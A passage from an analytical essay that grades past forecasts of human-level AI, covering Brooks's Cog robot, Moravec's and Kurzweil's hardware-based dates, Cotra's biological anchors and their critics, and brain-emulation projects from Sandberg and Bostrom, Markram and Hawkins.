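| Source of progress | Progress came from networks trained mostly on text and pictures, not from robots interacting with the world | Wrong |
| Order of abilities | Language and mathematics advanced before skilled movement | Wrong |
| Resources | The computers of the 1990s were far too slow for a robot with a child's mind | Wrong |
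| Date | Cog did not reach its goals in five years, or later | Wrong |
| Survival of parts | Agents check the world as they act, but hand-built layers are not what makes leading systems capable | Partly right |

The verdict on resources is based on the 1993 proposal's claim that there was, for the first time, "plausibly enough computation available." The fastest part the team hoped to add was a vision processor expected to perform a trillion operations a second, about 1% of Moravec's later estimate for the brain. The verdict on the date is a little harsh. The US National Science Foundation turned down the original proposal, but the team found other money and worked on Cog for about a decade.

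These scores underrate Brooks. He was right that symbolic AI was in trouble and that everyday movement would be extremely hard, but he earned little credit for either on the five questions. His approach also produced useful machines when much of AI did not.

Brooks has been more cautious since. In 2018 he gave each of the four main approaches to AI, including his own, eight or nine points on a scale where a human child scored 600. He guessed that human-level AI would take hundreds of years, and it is too early to judge that guess. The same year, he predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and that somebody had already published papers on it. Both parts came true with large language models (LLMs), though he admits he had "no idea it would be LLMs".

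## Moravec and Kurzweil: forecasting from computer hardware

Brooks and Stein thought in 1993 that there was plausibly enough computation for a robot with a child's mind. Moravec had been trying to estimate how much a mind would need since the early 1970s, when his laboratory's mainframe proved far too slow even for simple stereo vision. He estimated the computing power of the brain, extended the falling price of computers into the future, and found the date when that much computing would become affordable. Ray Kurzweil later made this method famous. It includes no design for a mind, but it came closer than most of the designs to predicting the decade in which AI began to advance rapidly.

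### From the retina to the 2020s

Moravec started with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understood it fairly well and robot vision programs did a similar job. Moravec's 1998 calculation works like this:

1. The retina sends signals down about a million nerve fibres. Each reports edges or movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second.
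2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it is worth about 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.
4. In 1990, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS, so a $1,000 brain was about 27 doublings away. If computing per dollar doubled every 18 months, as it had in the 1980s, that would take until 2030. If it doubled every year, as it seemed to be doing by the late 1990s, it would take until about 2017.

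Moravec read the date off a chart of 150 computers and predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

The third step is the shakiest, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computation for its size as the retina. Moravec checked the result against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match that speed. That is about a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess. The comparison is weak support for the estimate, because the computing power a task requires depends heavily on how well people know how to program it. In 2009 a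 program on a mobile phone played at grandmaster level while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second.

Ten years earlier, in *Mind Children*, Moravec had scaled up from the retina by counting neurons. According to his 2004 recollections, that gave 10 trillion operations per second, which a $10,000 computer would reach by about 2020 or 2030. He later scaled by volume instead because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. The 1998 forecast required ten times the speed at a tenth of the price, or 100 times as much computing per dollar. But newer data also suggested that prices were falling faster than he had thought, and the two corrections happened to cancel out, so the date hardly moved.

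Supercomputers passed the 1988 figure in the early 2000s. In 2004 Virginia Tech built one from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. No machine of that size produced anything like a human mind, so speed alone was not enough. But Moravec had not expected anyone to use supercomputers to build a human-like mind. In 1998 he saw no reason to tie up a $20 million machine "to develop one ersatz-human" when real humans were plentiful.

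Moravec also argued, correctly, that AI's slow progress in its first few decades was a poor guide to how fast it would improve once its computers did. Some people had taken that slow progress as a sign that AI would take centuries. From 1960 to 1990, general computing power grew 100,000-fold, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS because research groups had gone from sharing a few machines that cost millions to buying many cheap ones. Moravec put 1 MIPS at barely the level of an insect.

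### Kurzweil's brain and Kurzweil's software

Kurzweil based his estimate on the brain's connections, which number about 100 trillion. He assumed that each performs about 200 calculations a second, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ a second, or 200 times Moravec's figure. Moravec had estimated what an efficient program would need to do the brain's job, while Kurzweil's number is closer to a count of the brain's signals. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded AI safety work, reviewed several such methods and concluded that 10¹⁵ calculations a second would more likely than not be enough to do the brain's job.

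In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil expected a $4,000 computer to match the brain's speed by 2019. His 2008 Scientific American article *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine*, which draws on his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, predicted a $1,000 computer that fast by around 2020. By 2029, the average personal computer would equal 1,000 brains and people would have "largely mastered" the software of intelligence. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that an AI will then be able to do everything a human can, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI.

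Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that the price trend would itself speed up, because each generation of technology helps build the next. On his chart of 49 machines, speed per dollar doubled every three years until 1950, then every two years until 1966, and every year by the end of the century. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and another technology to replace them, as transistors had replaced vacuum tubes.

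Kurzweil knew that fast hardware would not be enough. In Edge's *The Singularity* he called the hardware forecast generally accepted and the software "more controversial". The 2008 article mentions hand-written rules, neural networks and programs that evolve, but he relied on copying the brain. He expected researchers to scan it in thin slices, or send microscopic robots through its blood vessels, and then work out how each region processes information. By the 2020s, he expected, they would have complete, detailed maps and could rebuild the brain's design in a computer.

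In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that massively parallel neural networks would be in wide use by 2019. He was right, though he expected the same of genetic algorithms, which evolve their solutions. Neural networks take their basic idea from neurons, but language models came from training on text, and detailed brain scans played no part in their design.

### What $1,000 bought

In January 2025 the chip company Nvidia launched a graphics card, the RTX 5080, at $999. It performs about 56 trillion ordinary operations per second, and about twice as many, or roughly 10¹⁴, with the shorter numbers that suit neural networks. Moravec's price forecast therefore came true a few years early. The comparison slightly favors his forecast, since the card is only part of a computer and reaches this speed only on highly parallel work, but neural networks are that kind of work. Reaching this speed from 1 MIPS in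 1990 implies a doubling about every 16 months.

Kurzweil's forecast did much worse. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) found that even an Apple desktop costing over $10,000 performed only 11 trillion operations per second that year, about an 1,800th of what he had forecast. A more recent talk transcribed by Coconote, apparently one of Kurzweil's own, gives a current figure of 65 billion calculations per second for a dollar. At that price, $1,000 buys about a 300th of what he had expected by 2020. The doubling time also lengthened, though he had expected it to shrink. Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. If that rate continues, $1,000 will buy the computing power Kurzweil estimated for a human brain in about 2039.

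Moravec's hardware forecast was wrong about memory. He noticed that computers had always had about a megabyte of memory for each MIPS, and he assumed a byte for each of the brain's connections, which gave 100 million megabytes of memory for a brain. The 2025 card has 16,000 megabytes.

### Running a mind, training one and paying for it

Moravec and Kurzweil both use the brain's computing speed as their estimate of how much computing AI needs. With today's models, the computing needed to run AI can be separated from the computing needed to produce it.

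Kimi K2.6, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token, according to Epoch AI posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. A network performs about two operations per active parameter, so each token takes about 64 billion operations. At 50 tokens a second, the model performs 3.2 trillion operations per second, about as many as Moravec credited to Deep Blue.

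| Quantity | What they forecast | Leading models of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second to run it | 10¹⁴ (Moravec), 2 × 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil) | About 3 × 10¹² for one copy of Kimi K2.6 |
| Total operations to train it | No figure | More than 10²⁶ for the largest |
| Money | About $1,000 for the machine | About $400 million to train GPT-4.5 |

The cost of GPT-4.5 is an Epoch AI estimate cited in a comment on *Takeoff speeds update* (2025).

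A model like Kimi K2.6 therefore runs on about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. By the same figure, a brain would perform about 10²³ operations in its first thirty years (about 10⁹ seconds). But GPT-3 used three times that many in training, and the largest models now use over a thousand times that many. Training one of these on a $1,000 machine that matched Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed would take more than 30,000 years.

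Moravec partly anticipated this in a passing remark in 1998. He expected big computers "at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in a robot, to learn from large sets of examples. The makers would then copy the results into many cheaper machines. In a year, such a computer would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is close to the amount of computation later used to train large language models, at ten times the figure for GPT-3 and about a seventh of the usual estimate for GPT-4.

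Moravec was much further off about spending, although the same passage contains the reason. One trained program can serve millions of customers, so a company can afford to spend far more on training it than any single copy is worth. Epoch AI finds that training costs have grown 3.5 times a year and performance per dollar 1.49 times. Multiplying these gives growth in training compute of about 5.2 times a year, close to the measured fivefold growth. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth and cheaper chips for a quarter. Moravec could not have predicted the growth in spending from his price chart, which shows only how much computing a dollar buys.

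Moravec's date was partly luck. He underestimated both the computing power needed and the money companies would spend, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. To finish 10²⁶ operations in four months, a developer needs about 10¹⁹ per second, or 100,000 times his estimate for the brain. Companies were willing to spend several hundred thousand times his $1,000. Neither he nor Kurzweil considered where the training data would come from, although the web was growing quickly as they wrote.

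### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, revised the method to account for training. She forecast "transformative AI", which she defined in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years. This is a different goal from AGI, though many readers treated the two as the same.

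Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and then when a developer could afford it. For the first question she used several comparisons with biology, or anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives their central values and the weight she put on each:

| Anchor | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
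| A brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| A brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| A brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All the computation done by nervous systems during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all of these were far too low. The horizon is how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. A second's worth may be enough for predicting the next word, but running a research project could require years' worth. Each training example takes more compute at a longer horizon, so each step up in horizon multiplies the total compute by about 300.

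For the second question, Cotra assumed that the compute needed would halve every two to three years as methods improved, and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. These assumptions gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, raised the chance to 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050, partly because she now thought training with short horizons might be enough.

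### The objections and the results

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole approach, from Moravec to Cotra. He argued that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge. Only the first of these is easy to graph. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts. Machines use energy differently from brains, and he expected them to use computation differently too. Knowledge also accumulates, so an estimate of the computing power required that assumes today's methods will probably be too high.

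Cotra's model did allow for better methods, but Yudkowsky thought the allowance was much too small. He reckoned it implied that a network built with the methods of 2017, before the transformer, could match GPT-2 with only twice the compute. He was right to doubt this, because in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by far more than a factor of two.

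The comparison with energy is less convincing, because training compute has tracked AI progress closely and so was a sensible thing to forecast. But he was right that the brain is a poor guide to how much compute AI needs. Current models run on less computation than Moravec estimated the brain uses, but training them takes more than a thousand times what the brain would use in a lifetime by his estimate.

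Another critic, the blogger Nostalgebraist, complained that Cotra's elaborate model depended on only one or two inputs. He thought the important one was Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. He also noted that the forecast for better methods relied on a single study of image recognition, which found a 44-fold gain since AlexNet. Cotra had assumed a slower rate than that study found, and said she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

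This input caused most of the forecast's error. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective, finds that Cotra was about right on spending and chip prices, but that methods improved by about 200% a year, not the 30% she had expected. Some of that improvement probably came from better data, since Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* attributes the gain to training techniques and data together. Effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year. The retrospective gives the expected factor as 3.6, which may be a mistake, because it uses the same number for the actual growth in physical compute. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply to about 2.5.

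The retrospective suggests that correcting the growth rates would have produced a forecast of about 2030. *Takeoff speeds update*, which recalculates Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model, shows that this overstates the effect of the correction. Faster growth moves Davidson's date for full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift to about 2030 comes from an estimate that AI could already automate about 2.5% of AI research in 2024. The author admits that this estimate is hard to support with data.

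Some of Cotra's anchors can already be compared with events. If methods have become three times as efficient each year since 2020, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP today is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods. That exceeds the lifetime anchor, but the economy is not growing ten times faster. The short-horizon anchor is over a thousand times higher, but if effective compute grows 10.7 times a year, developers would reach it in about three years.

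Yudkowsky also thought a new approach would probably overtake deep learning if AGI took until the 2050s. None has, and Astral Codex Ten points out that progress has stayed smooth enough to measure in effective compute. He was right that Cotra's median was too late, but he offered few dates of his own. One was an even-odds bet on 2030, which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes as not entirely serious.

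### Grading Kurzweil's other predictions

Kurzweil published long lists of dated predictions, so his record is easier to score than Moravec's. However, Armstrong and colleagues' volunteers rated his predictions for 2009 as far less accurate than his own review did. In a repeat of the exercise for 2019, 34 volunteers made 3,078 assessments of 105 predictions. The results were considerably worse than for 2009, with more than half rated plainly false.

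Much of the disagreement over Kurzweil's record comes from predictions with several parts. For 2019, he wrote that computers would be largely invisible and embedded in walls, furniture, clothing, jewelry and bodies. A lenient grader can point to smart watches and wireless earphones, while a strict one can object that most tables still contain no computer. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* had similar difficulty grading his predictions.

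These lists mostly concern consumer technology and daily life, so they are weak evidence about his date for AI. Astral Codex Ten puts the current range of serious AGI forecasts at the late 2020s to the 2040s, so 2029 is early but no longer an outlier.

### How Moravec and Kurzweil score

| Question | Moravec | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Source of progress | Right: more computing power, with learning replacing hand-coding | Partly right: more computing power, but not a reverse-engineered brain |
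| Order of abilities | Partly right: skilled movement came late, but conversation did not | Made no claim |
| Resources | Partly right: the machine's speed and price, but not the cost of training | Wrong: the price was hundreds of times too low |
| Date | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |
| Survival of parts | Right: big computers train a model and other machines run copies | Wrong: no leading system uses software copied from a brain |

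Moravec's order comes from comparing human abilities to a landscape that computing power is slowly flooding. He placed arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computers still mostly can't match human movement. But although he placed both chess and theorem proving in the foothills, computers needed almost three more decades to get from beating the chess champion to competing with the best mathematicians. They could also hold a fluent conversation before they could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

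In 1998 Moravec predicted that computers would match even the human abilities hardest for them by about 2048. That date, unlike his date for the hardware, has not yet passed. Kurzweil's date for general AI, 2029, is much closer, and it could still prove right even though the hardware he predicted arrived late and the software came from a different source than he expected.

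## Plans to copy the brain

Kurzweil expected brain scans to supply the software for AI, but he left the work to neuroscientists. Some researchers had more detailed plans. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described how to scan one particular brain and run a copy of it. The neuroscientist Henry Markram wanted to build a typical brain from measurements of many animals. Jeff Hawkins, who had created the PalmPilot handheld computer, wanted to work out how the brain's outer layer learns, while ignoring most of the other biology. The plans differ mainly in how much someone must understand before the copy will work.

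### Scanning a brain and running it

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the brain's internal workings, from a simulation, which only matches its outward behavior. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

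The 2008 roadmap has three stages:

1. **Scanning.** Technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, so the images must be finer than that.
2. **Translation.** Software traces each neuron through the slices, finds the synapses (the junctions between neurons) and estimates how each one behaves.
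3. **Simulation.** A computer repeatedly works out how every part affects its neighbours, and connects the result to a simulated body.

Emulating a brain doesn't require knowing how it thinks, only what its parts are and how each responds to signals. But this works only if details below some level have little effect on the brain's overall behavior. A computer has such a level, so a program can imitate an old computer's logic operations without tracking its electric currents. In a turbulent fluid, by contrast, small swirls keep affecting large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged that emulation may be impossible if the brain has no suitable level.

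"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" (2008) listed eleven levels of detail at which a brain could be simulated, from whole mental functions (level 1) down to quantum physics (level 11). Most experts at a 2007 workshop thought a level between 4 and 6 would be enough.

| Level | What the computer tracks | Memory | Operations per second | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | When neurons fire, and the state of synapses | 8,000 terabytes | 10¹⁸ | 2019 to 2042 |
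| 5 | Also electric currents inside each neuron | 10,000 terabytes | 10²² | 2033 to 2068 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of chemicals | 1 million terabytes | 10²⁵ | 2044 to 2087 |

The speed for level 5 comes from dividing the brain into 10¹⁵ compartments and performing 1,000 operations on each, 10,000 times a second. The first year in each range is based on computing getting cheaper as fast as it had for supercomputers, and the second on the slower trend for ordinary computers. A budget of $1 billion would bring the dates forward by about 11 years on the faster trend and 19 on the slower one. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century.

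The slower trend has been fairly accurate. Under it, $1 billion would buy 10¹⁸ operations per second in about 2023, and Frontier, a US supercomputer that cost about $600 million, passed that speed in 2022. The faster trend was too optimistic. In 2025, $1 million of the graphics cards that met Moravec's price forecast would have reached only about 10¹⁷ operations per second.

### What researchers have mapped

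The first connectome, a complete wiring diagram of a nervous system, dates from 1986. It covers the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, and Zanichelli and colleagues put its cost at about $16,500 per neuron. Recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron, largely because AI now does most of the tracing.

The largest finished map covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that it contains more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. Even with AI, the reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

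Mammal brains are much harder to copy. The MICrONS Consortium (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, recorded about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched images, then mapped the tissue around them. The map covers a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the mouse's brain, and contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. About 84,000 of the cells are neurons, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Published a detailed map of the connections between brain cells in mice* (2025). People have checked only a small fraction of these neurons. In a human sample of similar size, they had fully checked 104 neurons.

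Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. At $100 per neuron, the price for zebrafish, a human brain with 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. Better AI has since made correction much cheaper, at least for samples of a cubic millimetre, where it now costs about as much as imaging. But the images of a human brain would still fill at least 2 billion terabytes.

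A complete map would not be enough either. Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that a connectome counts the synapses between two neurons but doesn't give their exact strength, their delay or the electrical properties of the neurons. Researchers can measure some of this by recording a living brain, but nobody has recorded over 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best results are about 80% for young zebrafish and half for the worm, mostly at speeds too slow to catch individual signals. Zanichelli and colleagues expect maps of large brains to become feasible long before matching recordings do, because a recording has to capture activity as it happens in a live animal, while microscopes can take years to scan dead tissue.

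### Simulated flies

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues found in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024) that a map can still predict a surprising amount. They turned an earlier map of a fly's brain into a level 4 model with very simple neurons. When a neuron fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of each neuron it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. If that voltage reaches a threshold, the receiving neuron fires too. Otherwise, the voltage leaks back towards its resting level.

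Suppose each synapse adds 0.5 millivolts and a neuron fires at 7 millivolts above rest. An input with ten synapses adds 5 millivolts, so the neuron needs two signals in quick succession to fire. The group tuned only one number, the effect of a single synapse, and took the rest from the map or from earlier studies.

When the researchers activated the model's sugar sensors, a neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis to feed fired. After they shuffled the connection strengths at random, this happened in only 1 of 100 simulations. They also activated 106 types of neuron, first in the model and then in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis. Ten of them did, as did four others that the model missed. The model was right for about 95% of the types, but answering "no" every time would have scored 87%, so its 10 correct predictions out of 11 are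 more impressive than its overall accuracy.

One type of neuron that the model got wrong seems to rely on neuropeptides, chemical signals that the model leaves out. The model's neurons are also silent until something activates them, so it misses cases where one neuron acts by quieting another that is normally active.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body and released a video of a virtual fly walking to food, cleaning itself and eating. According to Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a few signals from the brain model select and steer behaviors, while separate controllers, already trained to walk like a fly, move the legs. Learning and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. Many people took the virtual fly for an uploaded one, which is much more than Eon's account claims. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*,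 from the Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes emulation, objects that with such a body almost any signal would produce something that looks like fly behavior.

An experiment described in *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) supports this objection. In it, a trained network translated signals between a model of the worm's wiring and a simulated fly body. The body walked very much like a fly, although worms have no legs. Realistic movement is therefore poor evidence that a brain model is correct, and predictions about individual neurons, like those of Shiu's group, are a much better test.

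Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* identifies experimental data as the main bottleneck, ahead of hardware and algorithms. It suggests that faithful emulation of animals with under a million neurons is increasingly plausible, perhaps within a decade and for at most a few hundred million dollars. One reason for caution is that nobody has emulated the worm, even though its connectome was mapped forty years ago. For humans, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates "likely a few decades".

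### Markram and the Human Brain Project

Markram began the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005, without waiting for a complete map of any mammal's brain. His team recorded neurons in thin slices of young rats' brains and sorted them into types. They filled a block of simulated tissue with neurons of each type in realistic proportions, then added synapses where branches came close together, adjusting the number of synapses to match measured averages. A supercomputer then calculated the currents, at roughly the level of detail that the Oxford roadmap labels level 5.

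At a TED conference in July 2009, Markram said that a human brain could be built this way within ten years. In 2015 his team published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, the brain's outer layer. It reproduced several patterns of activity seen in real tissue but performed no task. By the time Blue Brain ended in December 2024, its largest detailed model of rat cortex had about 4.2 million neurons, around 2% of the number in a rat's brain.

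Markram had also persuaded the European Union to back a much larger effort, the Human Brain Project. It started in October 2013 with an announced budget of about €1 billion over ten years. The project aimed to simulate the human brain, improve the treatment of brain diseases and develop computers modelled on the brain.

In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists threatened to boycott the project in an open letter, and several hundred more signed later. They objected to how its leaders made decisions and to a plan that removed much of the research on thinking and behavior from the project's core. Many also thought it was far too early to simulate a whole human brain. A mediation panel agreed with many of the complaints, and in 2015 the project replaced the committee of Markram and two colleagues that had run it.

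After that the project concentrated on shared tools and data. It ended in September 2023 after spending about €600 million. It had produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, computer models that may help surgeons find where epileptic seizures start, and two large machines with neuron-like chips, but not a simulated human brain. According to an essay on the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, the two projects produced useful tools and data, but several original goals "proved harder to reach than expected".

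Markram's models fell short of a human brain by a factor of about 20,000 in neurons. More computing power would not have fixed this. Other groups have since run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, with highly simplified neurons, and learned mainly that the hardware can handle them. Markram's models had an enormous number of settings that nobody had measured, and there was no whole animal to check the results against. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap was better on this point because it called for testing the method on worms and insects before mammals.

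### Hawkins and the cortex's algorithm

Hawkins thought that copying every detail was unnecessary. His 2004 book *On Intelligence*, written with Sandra Blakeslee, builds on the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's observation that the cortex looks much the same in the areas for vision, hearing and touch. Hawkins concluded that the cortex probably runs a single algorithm everywhere, and that this algorithm mainly predicts what comes next. If somebody moved your front doorknob by a few centimetres, you would notice as soon as you reached for it, because your brain had predicted where your hand would meet it.

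He co-founded a company, Numenta, in 2005 to develop the idea as hierarchical temporal memory (HTM). Early versions worked differently, but the best-known one learns sequences like this:

1. The program turns each input into a pattern across 2,048 columns of simulated cells, with only about 40 columns active. Two unrelated patterns share on average 40 × 40 ÷ 2,048, or about 0.8, of their active columns, so they are hard to confuse even if some are wrong.
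2. Each column contains 32 cells that all respond to the same input but in different contexts. Suppose the program has learned the sequences A-B-C-D and X-B-C-Y. B activates the same columns in both, but different cells within them.
3. Active cells send signals to other cells. A cell that receives enough of them enters a predictive state, which means that it expects to be active next.
4. When the next input arrives, the predicted cells in its columns fire first and silence their neighbours. If no cell in a column predicted the input, all 32 fire, which marks it as a surprise.
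5. The program strengthens the connections behind correct predictions and weakens those behind wrong ones. After A-B-C it therefore expects D, and after X-B-C it expects Y.

HTM learns continuously from a stream of data, which today's language models still do badly. In a 2016 test, it predicted the number of taxi passengers in New York about as well as an LSTM and adapted faster when the pattern changed. It also scored about 70 out of 100 on a benchmark for spotting unusual events in data such as server records, compared with about 47 for a detector from Twitter. However, Numenta had designed that benchmark, and an outside entrant came within a point of HTM's score.

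HTM had no comparable success with language or large sets of photographs. One likely reason is that it adjusts each connection using only nearby activity. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, calculates how every connection in every layer contributed to the final error, which makes it much better at building useful features over many layers. By 2023 Numenta was selling software that ran transformers more efficiently on ordinary processors, although Hawkins continued to work on theories of the cortex.

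Hawkins correctly guessed that machines would learn by prediction and that one design could handle many kinds of input. Pretraining is learning by prediction, and the transformer handles text, images and sound with much the same design. He was wrong to think researchers would first have to extract the method from the cortex.

### What neuroscience gave to AI

A weaker claim is that neuroscience would supply useful ideas. Its best-known defence is *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis and three colleagues. They argued that studying the brain can suggest new algorithms and give researchers more confidence in existing ones. They rejected Blue Brain's approach of copying circuits, and did not think an algorithm had to be biologically realistic to be worth using.

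Convolution is the strongest example for plans to copy the brain. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in a cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge at one place and angle, and others that respond to the same edge across a wider area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network that alternates layers modeled on the two kinds of cell. Yann LeCun's group later trained a similar design with backpropagation, and AlexNet is a direct descendant. But an important shortcut came from engineering. The network uses the same small set of connection strengths at every position in the image, and brains have no known way of doing that. Transformers have since replaced convolution in language models and in much of computer vision.

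**Reward-prediction learning** has a more complicated history. A program estimates how much reward each situation will lead to, then corrects the estimate by the error

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where *r* is the reward just received, *V* is the estimated future reward and *γ* is a discount for delay. Take *γ* as 1 and suppose a monkey gets juice worth 1 after a light comes on. At first it expects nothing, so the juice gives an error of 1. Once it has learned the connection, the light gives the error of 1 and the expected juice gives 0. If the juice fails to come, the error is −1. In the 1990s, neuroscientists found that the firing of dopamine neurons in monkeys follows this pattern closely. But Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had already developed the method in the 1980s, partly from psychologists' theories of how animals learn. The brain data confirmed an algorithm that AI researchers already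 had. It is also not essential to today's reasoning models. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model without a learned estimate of future reward, by comparing each answer's score with the average for a group of answers.

**Attention** owes little to neuroscience beyond its name. Dzmitry Bahdanau, who proposed the version that led to the transformer, has said the idea came from translation exercises at school, where the eyes move back and forth between two texts. His supervisor Yoshua Bengio suggested the word "attention". Human attention is usually described as a narrow spotlight, whereas a transformer calculates a weight for every earlier token.

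Hassabis and colleagues also cited DeepMind's Atari program, which stored past experiences and trained on random samples of them. They compared this to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that replays recent events during rest. But Long-Ji Lin had introduced the technique in 1992 to make better use of scarce experience, two years before a well-known study reported replay in sleeping rats.

Several of the most important ingredients of modern AI have no clear source in neuroscience. Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, argued in 1989 that the brain was very unlikely to use backpropagation. Claude Shannon studied the prediction of text around 1950 as a problem in communication. Graphics chips and scaling laws did not come from brain research either. The Harvard psychologist Samuel Gershman reviewed this history and concluded that the brain inspired AI researchers only loosely,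 and that ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience. That seems about right for the period since 2012. AI drew more on neuroscience before then, since the idea of computing with networks of simple neurons came from the brain.

### Knowing that it is possible

The brain is strong evidence that intelligence can run on very little power and learn from far less data than current models use. A child learns to speak fluently from perhaps 100 million words or fewer, about 1/3,000 of GPT-3's training text. The brain's example also gave researchers a reason to keep working on neural networks when the results were poor.

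The brain is much weaker evidence about how to build such a system, because nobody knows which of its features make it so efficient. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed how hard this is to find out in 2017, when they used the methods of neuroscience on a 1970s computer chip with 3,510 transistors. Although they had the complete wiring diagram and could record everything, these methods did not reveal how the chip processes information. For example, when they disabled transistors one at a time, some turned out to be essential for the game Donkey Kong but not for two other games. A neuroscientist might have called these the Donkey Kong transistors, but they performed simple operations that weren't specific to the game.

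A defender of neuroscience could answer that the chip was not built to learn and that brain research has better theories to guide it. New maps of neural wiring may also help. Carlos Ribeiro, who contributed to the male fly map, said in Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* that the fly's wiring "could suggest principles" for more efficient AI. But no leading AI system is known to use a design taken from a connectome.

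### How the three plans score

| Question | Sandberg and Bostrom | Markram | Hawkins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of progress | Made no claim | Wrong | Partly right |
| Order of abilities | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | Made no claim |
| Resources | Partly right | Wrong | Partly right |
| Date | Not yet decided | Wrong | Made no claim |
| Survival of parts | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

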